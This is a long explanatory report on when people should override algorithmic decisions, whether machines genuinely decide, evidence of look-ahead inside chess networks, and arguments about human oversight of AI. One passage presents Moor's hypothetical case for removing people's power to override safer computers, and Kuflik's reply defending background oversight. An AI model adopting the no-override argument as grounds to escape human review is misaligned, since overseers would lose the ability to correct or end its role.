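The better the machine, the harder it is for a person to improve its decisions. If the machine is right in 99 of 100 cases and a reviewer reverses 10 of its decisions, at most 91 of the final decisions will be right. Even if she catches the machine's only error, her other nine reversals replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

The break-even point changes if some errors are worse than others. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor is right to change the machine's "healthy" to "ill" whenever the chance of illness is above 10%, even though this may lower their combined accuracy. But the machine's developers could also set it to raise the alarm at 10%. The difference in harm is therefore a reason to have a doctor override the machine only if the developers have not done this or the doctor has information the machine lacks.

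### Why people choose the wrong cases

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that warned them about important events but sometimes missed one. These students noticed only 59% of the events the computer missed, while students without a computer noticed 97% of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, about 65% of students followed it, even though it contradicted the gauges, which the researchers had told them were always right.

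People also sometimes trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how well business students would do, and let them choose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or on a statistical model's. About two thirds of those who had not seen the model make predictions chose the model. Only about a quarter of those who had seen it make predictions, including some mistakes, chose it, although they could see that it was more accurate than they were. They seem to have forgiven their own errors more easily than the model's.

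Telling people to trust machines more would reduce this aversion but worsen automation bias. Campagner and colleagues point out that although the aversion leads people to reject good advice, it can also help them stick to a correct judgement when the machine is wrong.

A third cause is reduced effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess job applications with the help of an algorithm. Recruiters with a better algorithm spent less time on each application, followed its recommendations more readily, and were less accurate than recruiters with a worse one. Economists have modelled this loss of motivation. Campagner and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they call a "dominance trap", in seven sets of medical data. Where the algorithm was much better than the doctors, the doctors corrected fewer of its errors.

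People who rely on a machine may also lose the skill they would need to correct it. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their hospitals introduced AI assistance, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, the rate in examinations done without AI fell to 22.4%. This evidence is contested. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas.

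### Judges and doctors

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They estimated the missing outcomes partly by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. When judges overrode the algorithm, 10% of them did better than it and 90% did worse. Most did no better than if they had picked the cases at random.

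A court could raise its accuracy by letting only that 10% of judges override the algorithm. But it would need long records to identify them, and it would have to tell the other judges that their discretion made decisions worse. The finding also depends on the algorithm, since the Dane County judge needlessly demanded cash bail less often than the formula would have.

In the first major trial to give doctors a modern language model, they gained almost nothing from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and a randomly chosen half could use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but the size of that lead is uncertain because there were only six cases and the researchers wrote its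 prompts carefully.

In later trials, AI helped doctors more, but doctors with AI still did no better than AI alone. In 2025 Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to treat patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The same year, in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested a system designed for collaboration, which gave its own opinion and then compared it with the doctor's. Doctors with ordinary resources were right about 75% of the time. With the system, they were right 82% of the time if they gave their own opinion first and 85% if they saw the system's first. The system alone was right about 90% of the time.

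Doctors' willingness to follow advice leads to worse decisions when the advice is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, a language model's advice on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors.

### Tests with newer models

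Experiments from before 2023 might overstate what people can add now, because weaker machines left more for people to correct. Or they might understate it, if newer models give better explanations. Two studies from 2026 tested this with non-expert volunteers recruited online.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with human volunteers on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The model got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of the volunteers got 49.9%. Letting the volunteers answer when the model's confidence was low enough, compared with either a threshold or their own confidence, raised the total to only 69.3%. The volunteers were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little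 to identify those questions.

On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions rather than spotting wrong ones.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose 3,957 questions on which people and models were closer in ability. Groups of three volunteers got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect referee choosing between their answers would have got 78.0%. The referees the researchers built did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

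People were also less useful as a check on the model when they had its help. Without help, the groups correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. After seeing up to three answers that Sonnet considered likely, they correctly answered only 20.6% of those questions. Their overall accuracy hardly changed because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design this comparison to show cause and effect.

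*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, had reported a better result. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. The AI's confidence was a fairly reliable guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

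The researchers then gave people various kinds of help. When people saw the fact-checker's verdict and its confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, the total rose to 91.3%, so the person and machine together did better than either alone, even though the machine was better than the person. But as people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and showing them the verdict made them worse.

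The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which may exaggerate the gain a little, although a range of thresholds worked. The machine decided about 85% of cases alone, and people decided the rest without being able to defer to its verdict, whereas in the usual arrangement a person can override any decision.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

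Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned parts of the task to people and machines in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. A much larger example comes from Swedish hospitals.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for signs of cancer. Almost all the women are healthy, so most of this work is confirming that there are no such signs. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which a program first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then examined the low-risk images, and two examined the high-risk ones, on which the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

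Full screening results appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Radiologists using the program found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, under the standard procedure. The rate of false alarms was about the same, at 1.5% with the program and 1.4% without it. Radiologists using the program did 44% fewer mammogram readings.

The program helped partly by deciding where the second radiologist should spend time, and this didn't require anyone to judge case by case whether to trust it. Its marks on suspicious areas are closer to ordinary advice and could cause automation bias, but results still improved overall. The trial demonstrates augmentation but can't demonstrate synergy, because it had no group in which the program decided alone.

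Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the patient. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. In results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%. The confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the program may not have reduced the number, but the trial met its goal of showing that the new procedure was not substantially worse. The trial has not yet shown whether the program reduces deaths from breast cancer.

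## Is a machine's choice a decision?

This report has so far used "decision" in a narrow sense, in which a machine makes a decision whenever it selects a course of action. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that machines don't make decisions in any fuller sense. They can hold this view and still accept that chess engines beat grandmasters. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether they can match or surpass people, and chess results bear mainly on the second.

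### Does the designer make the program's decisions?

An old argument that machines don't make decisions is that a program only carries out what its designer decided. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every computer, then IBM's programmers beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, using the computer Deep Blue as a tool.

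A program can beat the person who wrote it, as Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) acknowledged. But such a win might come only from speed and accuracy, as when a calculator beats its inventor at long division. In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a machine could play with deeper strategy than its designer had. A principle he took from Descartes, that a cause must contain at least as much perfection as its effect, suggests that it can't.

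Ashby answered that it can, roughly as follows:

1. To design a player is to select one way of playing from all the possible ways.
2. Producing the possibilities takes no skill. A random source, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter, will eventually produce ways of playing that the designer would never have thought of.
3. The machine can do the selecting itself, by playing games and keeping whatever wins.
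4. The designer therefore has to supply only a source of variety and a test for winning, and can do both while being bad at chess.

Suppose a chess program has 20 on-off switches that affect how it judges positions. That makes 2²⁰ possible versions, or about a million. If they all play in a knockout tournament and the better version always wins its match, the best one is left after 20 rounds. The designer wrote the rules of the tournament but set none of the switches, and may have no idea why a particular switch works better off.

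With 100 switches there would be about 10³⁰ versions, far too many for a tournament, so in practice a machine has to improve in steps and build on earlier gains. AlphaZero did this when it learned chess from the rules alone. Its developers could not have taught it to play as it did, so Ashby was right that a designer's skill does not limit the machine's.

Ashby's argument doesn't show that the machine decides anything, though. His precedent was evolution, which produced the human brain by variation and selection, and few people would say that evolution decided to produce the brain.

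### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, attacked Lovelace's view more directly. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common assumption that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His evidence was checkers programs that used the records of earlier games to adjust the weights in their evaluation. After some hours of practice, they played much better than their programmers, although they were clumsy at finishing off a won game.

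Wiener worried mainly about time. He accepted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps not until it has finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel the position of his legs. An off switch likewise doesn't help an operator who learns too late that he should have used it. If a bottle factory is programmed only to maximize output, its owner may be bankrupt before he discovers that he has six months' worth of bottles he can't sell. Wiener also feared that a machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points in a war the country didn't survive, if the scoring differed from what the country actually wanted.

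Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer supplied. A program might one day rewrite its own rules or design a better machine, but only after someone had told it how. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or regard human will as an illusion.

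Samuel (1981) still held this view when he commented on an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener. He endorsed the paper's claim that machines have no independent will and threaten people only by embodying human stupidity. He called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession".

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in could mean that the program and its inputs fix the output, which is true of most programs, or that a person chose the output, which is often false. If a host tells her assistant to invite the first ten people who reply, her instruction and the order of the replies determine the guest list, but she has not chosen the tenth guest. Similarly, Samuel did not choose the moves his program used to beat him, or he would have foreseen them. Nobody designed the Go program KataGo to overlook surrounded rings of stones.

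The argument about will is harder to assess. Some writers of the time treated it as almost a matter of definition. *Can Machines Think*, a philosophy paper from the 1950s, cites a dictionary that contrasts a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". A definition like that can't settle what a particular machine lacks. Samuel's choice between magic and illusion also leaves out compatibilism, the popular view that human will is real even if every human action has ordinary physical causes. On that view, whether a machine could have a will depends on what goes on inside it, and having been built by someone does not rule it out.

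Samuel was right in the narrower sense that the program's aim came from him. The program worked out the moves and could find new ways to win at checkers, but it could not make losing its goal or give up checkers for bridge.

This does not refute Wiener's warning, because the bottle factory has no will either, yet it bankrupts its owner by following his instruction exactly. The warning's claim about speed is weaker, because designers can often make a machine wait. But a delay helps only if someone can recognise a bad choice in that time.

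### Moor's case that a checkers program decides

Samuel's checkers program was also Moor's main example, but Moor drew the opposite conclusion. Samuel had estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve 10⁴⁰ move choices, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. So the program couldn't simply calculate the right move. It had to find the available moves, look a few turns ahead, evaluate the resulting positions with a polynomial (a weighted sum of board features) and choose on that basis. Moor considered this a model example of decision-making in the broad sense.

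He replied to three objections:

- **The program merely calculates.** Moor answered that arithmetic is only one way to describe what a computer does. A person could choose her moves with the same polynomial, much more slowly, and she would still be deciding. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that arithmetic and deciding exclude each other. But the person could also decide to stop using the polynomial, and Samuel's program could not.
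- **The program is not conscious.** People often choose clothes or food without knowing why, and drivers make complicated choices in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. So a decision need not be conscious. It doesn't follow that something which is never conscious can decide. One could hold that the driver's choices count as decisions because they serve aims, such as getting home, that she consciously has at other times. Moor did not rule this out.
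- **People decide, and only use the computer to do it.** Moor thought that this confused the power to decide with the ability. Americans use their president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. The comparison shows that being used is compatible with deciding. It can't show that the computer decides, since people also use coins.

Moor also considered Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will stop or run forever. Nobody has shown that people can do this either. Moor expected computers to be better at it than people, though not infallible.

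Moor's broad sense of "decision" oddly excludes some perfect play. Chess engines can consult tables that list the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. An engine that takes its move from such a table plays perfectly, but it decides only in the narrow sense because it doesn't weigh alternatives. A weak engine that compares three moves and picks the wrong one has still decided in the broad sense.

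The philosopher Ned Block gave a more extreme example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. It would sound like an intelligent person, but Block thought all the intelligence belonged to the people who had written the conversations. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He denied that this was human chauvinism, because Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent.

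### Weizenbaum on calculation and judgement

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by text. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and applied a rule for rearranging the words around them. If the user wrote "everybody", for example, the program could ask whom in particular they had in mind. Weizenbaum was startled at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. They found it natural to describe ELIZA as understanding them, which shows how easily people overestimate programs. This weakens one of the points in favour of Samuel's program, that people naturally describe it as deciding.

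Weizenbaum set out his objections in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Just Tech's short summary of the book, which has the same title, reduces them to a contrast between deciding, which is computation and can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgement and makes us human. The book uses these terms less consistently. In a passage on page 44, quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum says that a decision reached by logic alone should not be called a "judgment", because it is a calculation with only one possible outcome. But on page 227 he writes that computers can make judicial decisions and even "psychiatric judgments", and objects that they ought not to be given such tasks. They may sometimes reach correct decisions, he says, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that people should not give computers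 tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knows how to make a computer wise.

Having only one possible outcome doesn't separate machines from people very well. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question, but this doesn't make it wiser. And a judge who hears a one-sided case may be certain to rule one way because she judges well.

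Weizenbaum argued that the bases of a computer's decisions must be unacceptable because a computer is an outsider to human affairs, much as a person can be an outsider to a foreign culture. Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from abroad may know better than anyone in a village how to treat the people there, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. Moor added that "bases" could mean either the computer's internal workings or the justifications it gives, and that Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable.

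This counts against the strong words "always and necessarily". But the foreign physician is less of an outsider than a computer, because she has felt pain and expects to die. It's hard to see how that would help her choose an antibiotic, but it might help her understand why a patient would rather have two good months at home than six bad ones in hospital. A machine could have plenty of information about such preferences, though Weizenbaum and Moor disagree about whether that would be enough.

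### Prediction, understanding and commitment

Of the later philosophers who tried to say more exactly what a machine would need in order to decide, Daniel Dennett required the least. In papers from 1971 onwards and in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. One can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, by tracing the currents in its circuits, or from its design, by reading the program. Neither method is practical in the middle of a game. The third way, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires. Someone who sees that only one move avoids checkmate can predict that the computer will make it, without knowing anything about the program. Dennett held that any system we can predict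 reliably and in detail this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact about whether it does.

It would then be pedantic to deny that an engine decides. Critics object that the stance works for too many things. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder. Dennett accepted this and held that a thermostat differs from a person in degree, since it has only a few possible beliefs and a person has an enormous number. A chess engine is in between, because it can respond to countless positions but can't do anything except play chess.

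John Searle thought that Deep Blue did not even play chess. In *I Married a Computer*, a 1999 book review, he imagined a man locked in a room who doesn't know chess. People pass him symbols that mean nothing to him, he looks them up in a rule book, and he passes other symbols back. The symbols stand for chess positions and moves, and the rule book is so good that he wins. Searle said that the man understands nothing about chess, and that Deep Blue is in the same situation. He concluded that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers.

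A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole might play chess even though he doesn't, just as a brain can play chess though no single brain cell does. Searle had answered a similar reply to his earlier argument about a man who manipulates Chinese characters by saying that the man could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. That answer is less convincing for chess. The Chinese word for "river" refers to something outside the room that the man can't connect with it, whereas a bishop in chess is simply whatever moves diagonally. A man who had memorised rules good enough to beat Kasparov would understand at least something about how bishops move. Searle's argument is therefore stronger for a bail program, because its symbols stand for a defendant and the months he may spend in jail.

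His remark about the engineers has the same problem as Lovelace's view. The engineers built the machine that won, but none of them could have found its moves.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished judgement from "reckoning", his term for what computers do, and granted that they do it extremely well. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to the world that a system's symbols represent. A system with judgement would know the difference between its records and the things recorded, care whether the records were right, and give them up when they were not. For example, if a defendant's file lists three missed court dates, and he was in hospital for all three, a program that reckons will score the file, while a judge with good judgement will treat it as evidence about the man and ask why he missed them.

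A developer could add a field for hospital stays, just as one can add broken legs to a formula for predicting trips to the cinema. But Smith argues that something else relevant will always be missing from the record, and that only a system that cares about the man will keep looking for it. Many officials don't care enough to look, so by his standard they too are only reckoning. His distinction explains why machines could surpass people at chess without what he calls judgement, since a correct record of a chess position leaves nothing out.

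More recent work has mostly tried to describe what AI systems do without waiting for agreement about their minds. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2025), Luciano Floridi argues that these systems are a new kind of agent, one that can pursue goals and adapt without understanding anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers suggests that we speak of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system with the belief, whether or not it really has it. One could say in the same way that an engine quasi-decides. This is a sensible way to talk and keeps what is useful in Dennett's approach, but it leaves open the question that Searle and Smith were asking.

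### What happens inside a chess network

Some of these accounts depend on how a machine reaches its choice, which researchers can investigate. In their mapping study of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that a strong move is not necessarily evidence that a system planned ahead, and they did not count good moves alone as such evidence when they classified studies.

The clearest reason for caution in calling a machine's choice a decision is a DeepMind network that plays strong chess without searching ahead through possible lines of moves. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million games, had the chess engine Stockfish score every legal move, and trained the network to predict the scores, using about 15 billion examples. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program picks the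 move with the highest estimate.

The network also had trouble finishing games. When nearly every move was winning, it could switch from one winning plan to another without giving checkmate, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. A person who had decided on a plan several moves earlier would not usually have this problem.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that people grasp a situation as a whole, without analysing it step by step, and that nobody could program this ability. Moor replied that processes we are unaware of might still be computable. The DeepMind network supports Moor, at least for chess, because it recognises strong moves at a glance entirely by computation.

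But a network that runs no search program may still look ahead in some way. Jenner and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, which suggests moves before Leela's search begins, and gave it puzzles in which the right move works only because of what comes two turns later. They found three kinds of evidence:

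- They altered the network's internal information about one square at a time. Altering the square to which the player's *next* move would go, after the opponent's reply, disrupted the choice of the current move far more than altering most other squares did.
- Some components of the network carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones.
- A simple program that read only the network's internal state could identify that later move in 92% of cases.

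The first result is the most important because it shows that the network used the information about later moves. A network could contain such information without it affecting the choice of move. The researchers selected puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't, so the findings may not hold for ordinary positions. In a follow-up study, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz found signs that the same network processes information about moves up to seven ahead and about more than one line of play. He also found that this varies a lot between positions.

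Nobody programmed the network to look ahead. It learned to do so because that helped it predict good moves, which counts against Samuel's claim that a machine can't do such things until someone has instructed it how to proceed. The findings bear unevenly on the other accounts:

| Account | What it requires | Does evidence of look-ahead matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Moor | Finding options, weighing them and selecting one | Somewhat. The DeepMind network already compares moves, but look-ahead makes it clearer that Leela's weighs their consequences. |
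| Block | The right kind of inner process | Yes. It suggests that the network does more than recall stored answers. |
| Dennett | Behaviour that fits beliefs and desires | Only a little. It helps to explain why the predictions succeed. |
| Searle | Understanding what the symbols mean | No. Looking ahead could be more manipulation of symbols. |
| Smith | Commitment to the world beyond the symbols | No. It would be better reckoning. |

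Experiments on a chess network are unlikely to change the mind of anyone who agrees with Searle or Smith, since they don't dispute how well it calculates. But someone who agrees with Moor or Block should accept that one engine can decide while another doesn't, depending on what researchers find inside them.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a machine's choice is a decision matters less than one might expect, because people can give authority to things that plainly don't decide. In November 2017, an election for a seat in Virginia's House of Delegates ended in a tie after a recount. An official drew one of two names from a bowl in January 2018, and the winner's party kept control of the chamber. The draw involved no judgment of the candidates, but it settled the election because state law provided for it.

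A court could give a bail program's orders legal effect. If the program then ordered a defendant detained, the defendant would go to jail whether the program had made a decision, made a quasi-decision or only manipulated symbols. Moor wrote that to delegate the power to make decisions is to delegate control, and the court would have delegated control in all three cases.

The answer does affect how people describe what the court has done. On Moor's view, the program decided that this man should go to jail, while on Searle's view it decided nothing. The developers never heard of the defendant, and the judge may not have opened his file. They decided only to install the program and to let its orders stand. So if only people can decide, nobody decided this man's case, which is a problem for a court whose law requires a judicial officer to decide it.

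## If only results matter, who should have the final word?

Suppose that whoever would get the best results should have the final word, leaving aside for now whether anyone has a right to decide. A less accurate person can still be a better choice than a more accurate machine, because accuracy is only one of the things that affect the results. People may work harder when they are in charge, they may value making the decision themselves, and they may catch mistakes that a machine can't.

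Moor took roughly this approach. He wanted people to regard computer decision-making "instrumentally", which means letting a computer decide when that better serves human goals and values. He considered three rules that would limit computers more strictly, and rejected each by describing a case where breaking it would have better consequences.

### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor saw the appeal of a rule that computers should never make decisions people want to make, but thought other things could matter more than the pleasure and freedom of choosing. Having a computer decide which shoe you put on first would be a pointless intrusion, even though it could do so competently. But if a computer chose medical treatments far better than people do, and so saved many lives, Moor thought there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it choose, even if people would rather choose themselves.

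The philosopher Arthur Kuflik described cases in which wanting to decide matters more. In *Computers in Control*, a 1999 paper that Weckert (2007) reprinted in the anthology *Computer Ethics*, he imagined a system called Gift-Perfect that works out what your mother would like for her birthday, orders it and pays from your account. It may choose better presents than you do, but much of the point of a present is to show that you thought about her. Similarly, people gain little from having a computer do their crossword.

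These examples don't refute an approach based on results, since your involvement is part of what makes the result good. People do seem to value being involved. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that when people judged how much to hand over to AI agents, they considered the experience of taking part as well as trust and money. The rule fails because it has no exceptions, but wanting to decide is still a reason to let someone decide, and a stronger one when mistakes do little harm.

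Another rule is that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor answered that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer. If a night worker misroutes 2 parcels in every 1,000 and a machine misroutes 5, the three extra mistakes may be worth accepting to end a job that nobody wants. By the same reasoning, a person can be a better choice than a more accurate machine for reasons other than accuracy.

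The last rule is that computers should never make decisions that people can't override. Moor imagined a case where computers drive much more safely than people, and accidents rise sharply when people override them. There would then be a persuasive argument for removing the override. His case was hypothetical, but the experiments on overriding suggest that people often do make decisions worse when they override a machine that decides better than they do.

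### Kuflik's case for oversight

Kuflik replied that a machine can be more reliable overall without being more reliable in every situation that people can recognise. A pilot should not take over from the autopilot on a normal flight because he thinks he could save 5% of the fuel. But if the plane is heading for a mountain, he would be foolish to leave the autopilot in control just because it has the better record.

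Kuflik therefore distinguishes an unlimited power to override from one that applies only in well-defined emergencies. Suppose that on a million flights an autopilot would cause ten crashes, and the crew could see the danger and prevent eight of them. Suppose also that when a crew takes over needlessly, the plane crashes one time in a thousand. If crews do this on 2,000 flights, they cause about two crashes, and the total falls from ten to four. If they do it on 50,000 flights, they cause about fifty, and the total rises to 52. The override is worth having only if crews mostly save it for emergencies. Kuflik suggests that before overriding, trained staff should check with one another that they are seeing the same thing.

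Stopping a machine can take much less skill than doing its job. Kuflik discusses the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave a Texas patient a fatal overdose because of a software fault. The patient cried out in agony, but a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik argues that the staff should have been ready to switch the machine off, not that they should have given the treatment by hand. Similarly, a patient who could never diagnose illness as well as her doctor can still tell that he is drunk.

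Kuflik accepts that in rare cases people might do better to give up even the emergency override. But he thinks they should never give up "background oversight", the power to review a machine's performance from time to time and to change or end its role. He argues that anyone competent to judge that a machine deserves authority should also be competent to judge later whether it still does.

This is compatible with Moor's driving example. A government could forbid passengers to override their cars and still take the cars off the road if crashes increased. Moor wrote that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why it should decide, and Kuflik doubted that he and Moor really disagreed. Kuflik also thought that giving up oversight would be irresponsible in itself, but the argument from results is strong enough without that claim. A review is usually a small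 burden compared with the harm of leaving a failing system in place for years. But reviews can't prevent a disaster that is over before anyone notices the fault, as Wiener's warning about speed implies.

### Who sets the aims

Moor did support one absolute prohibition, which was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. We judge every other decision by these goals, and by definition there are no further goals by which to judge the goals themselves. A computer that could change our basic goals might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. Moor thought the prohibition would rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic values.

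The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that this prohibition is impossible to keep because values are intertwined with computer decision-making. A program used in bail decisions, for example, can end up setting priorities. Suppose it recommends jail for anyone with at least a 25% chance of missing court. Of every four people exactly at the cutoff, one would have missed court and three would have come back. The program therefore treats one missed court date as equal to jailing three people who would have come back, even if nobody chose that ratio.

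Moor's wording makes this harder for him, because the balance between liberty and safety is a priority among basic values. His best defence is that people can choose the ratio and leave the program to apply it. This works if the ratio is a number that someone can look up and change, but less well if a system affects priorities by choosing what people see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies economists' distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that selects the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers sign off on every decision.

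Johnson is right that nobody can keep values out of the machine, but people can still insist on being able to find and change its priorities. They need that power even if the machine is better than they are at everything else, because it counts as better only by the aims they set.

### How authority affects effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give another reason to leave a person in charge, which is that authority can make her work harder. Their model has a principal, such as the owner of a business, a human agent, such as a manager, and an AI. They have to choose one of several projects:

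1. The owner gives the final decision to either the manager or the AI.
2. The manager chooses her effort, *e*, which is the probability that she finds out what the projects are worth. More effort costs her more.
3. The AI finds out with probability *E*, without any effort.
4. Whichever of the two lacks authority can report what it found, and the other chooses.

The owner's favourite project is worth *B* to the owner and *βb* to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth *αB* to the owner and *b* to her. The numbers *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and are higher when the two sides' interests are closer. Other projects would be disastrous, so if nobody knows what the projects are worth, the business does nothing and gets 0. The AI always selects the owner's favourite if it can identify it. The owner can therefore expect:

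manager decides: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

AI decides: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

If the manager's effort were the same either way, the AI should decide. Who decides matters only when both the manager and the AI know the projects' values, and in that case the AI picks the project the owner prefers.

But she works harder if she has the final word. Her work then makes a difference even when the AI finds something, because she can replace the owner's favourite with her own. If the AI decides, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing. Suppose *B* = 10, *b* = 1, *E* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.5, and an effort of *e* lowers her payoff by *e*²/2. She then chooses an effort of 1 − *Eβ* = 0.75 if she decides and 1 − *E* = 0.5 if the AI does.

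| Who decides | Manager's effort | Owner's payoff if *α* = 0.9 | Owner's payoff if *α* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.75 | 8.0 | 5.75 |
| AI | 0.50 | 7.25 | 6.5 |

With *α* = 0.9, the owner should put the manager in charge, although the AI's choices match the owner's wishes better. The only reason is that the manager works harder when she is in charge. Without that extra effort, putting her in charge would be worth only 7.0. With *α* = 0.6, she works just as hard but too often for her own benefit, so the AI should decide. The break-even point is *α* = 0.75.

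The model also implies that with *α* = 0.9, the owner would do best with no AI at all, because the manager would then put in full effort and the owner would get 9. Athey and colleagues conclude that a business may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one whose choices annoy its staff. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Athey's example of a manager who prefers to hire people like himself. If an unbiased AI recommends others, he has a reason to read every application to argue for his own candidate. If the AI can overrule him, his bias does less harm, but he has less reason to read the applications.

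This argument is theoretical, though it fits the experiment in which recruiters with a better algorithm put in less effort. It matters less for people who work hard out of professional pride or because someone checks their work. Giving people authority also only slows the decline in their effort as the AI improves. If *E* rises to 0.9 in the example, the manager's effort falls to 0.55 when she is in charge and 0.1 when she isn't. In the model, the AI should always decide once *E* is at least as high as *α*, so this reason for leaving people in charge disappears as machines improve.

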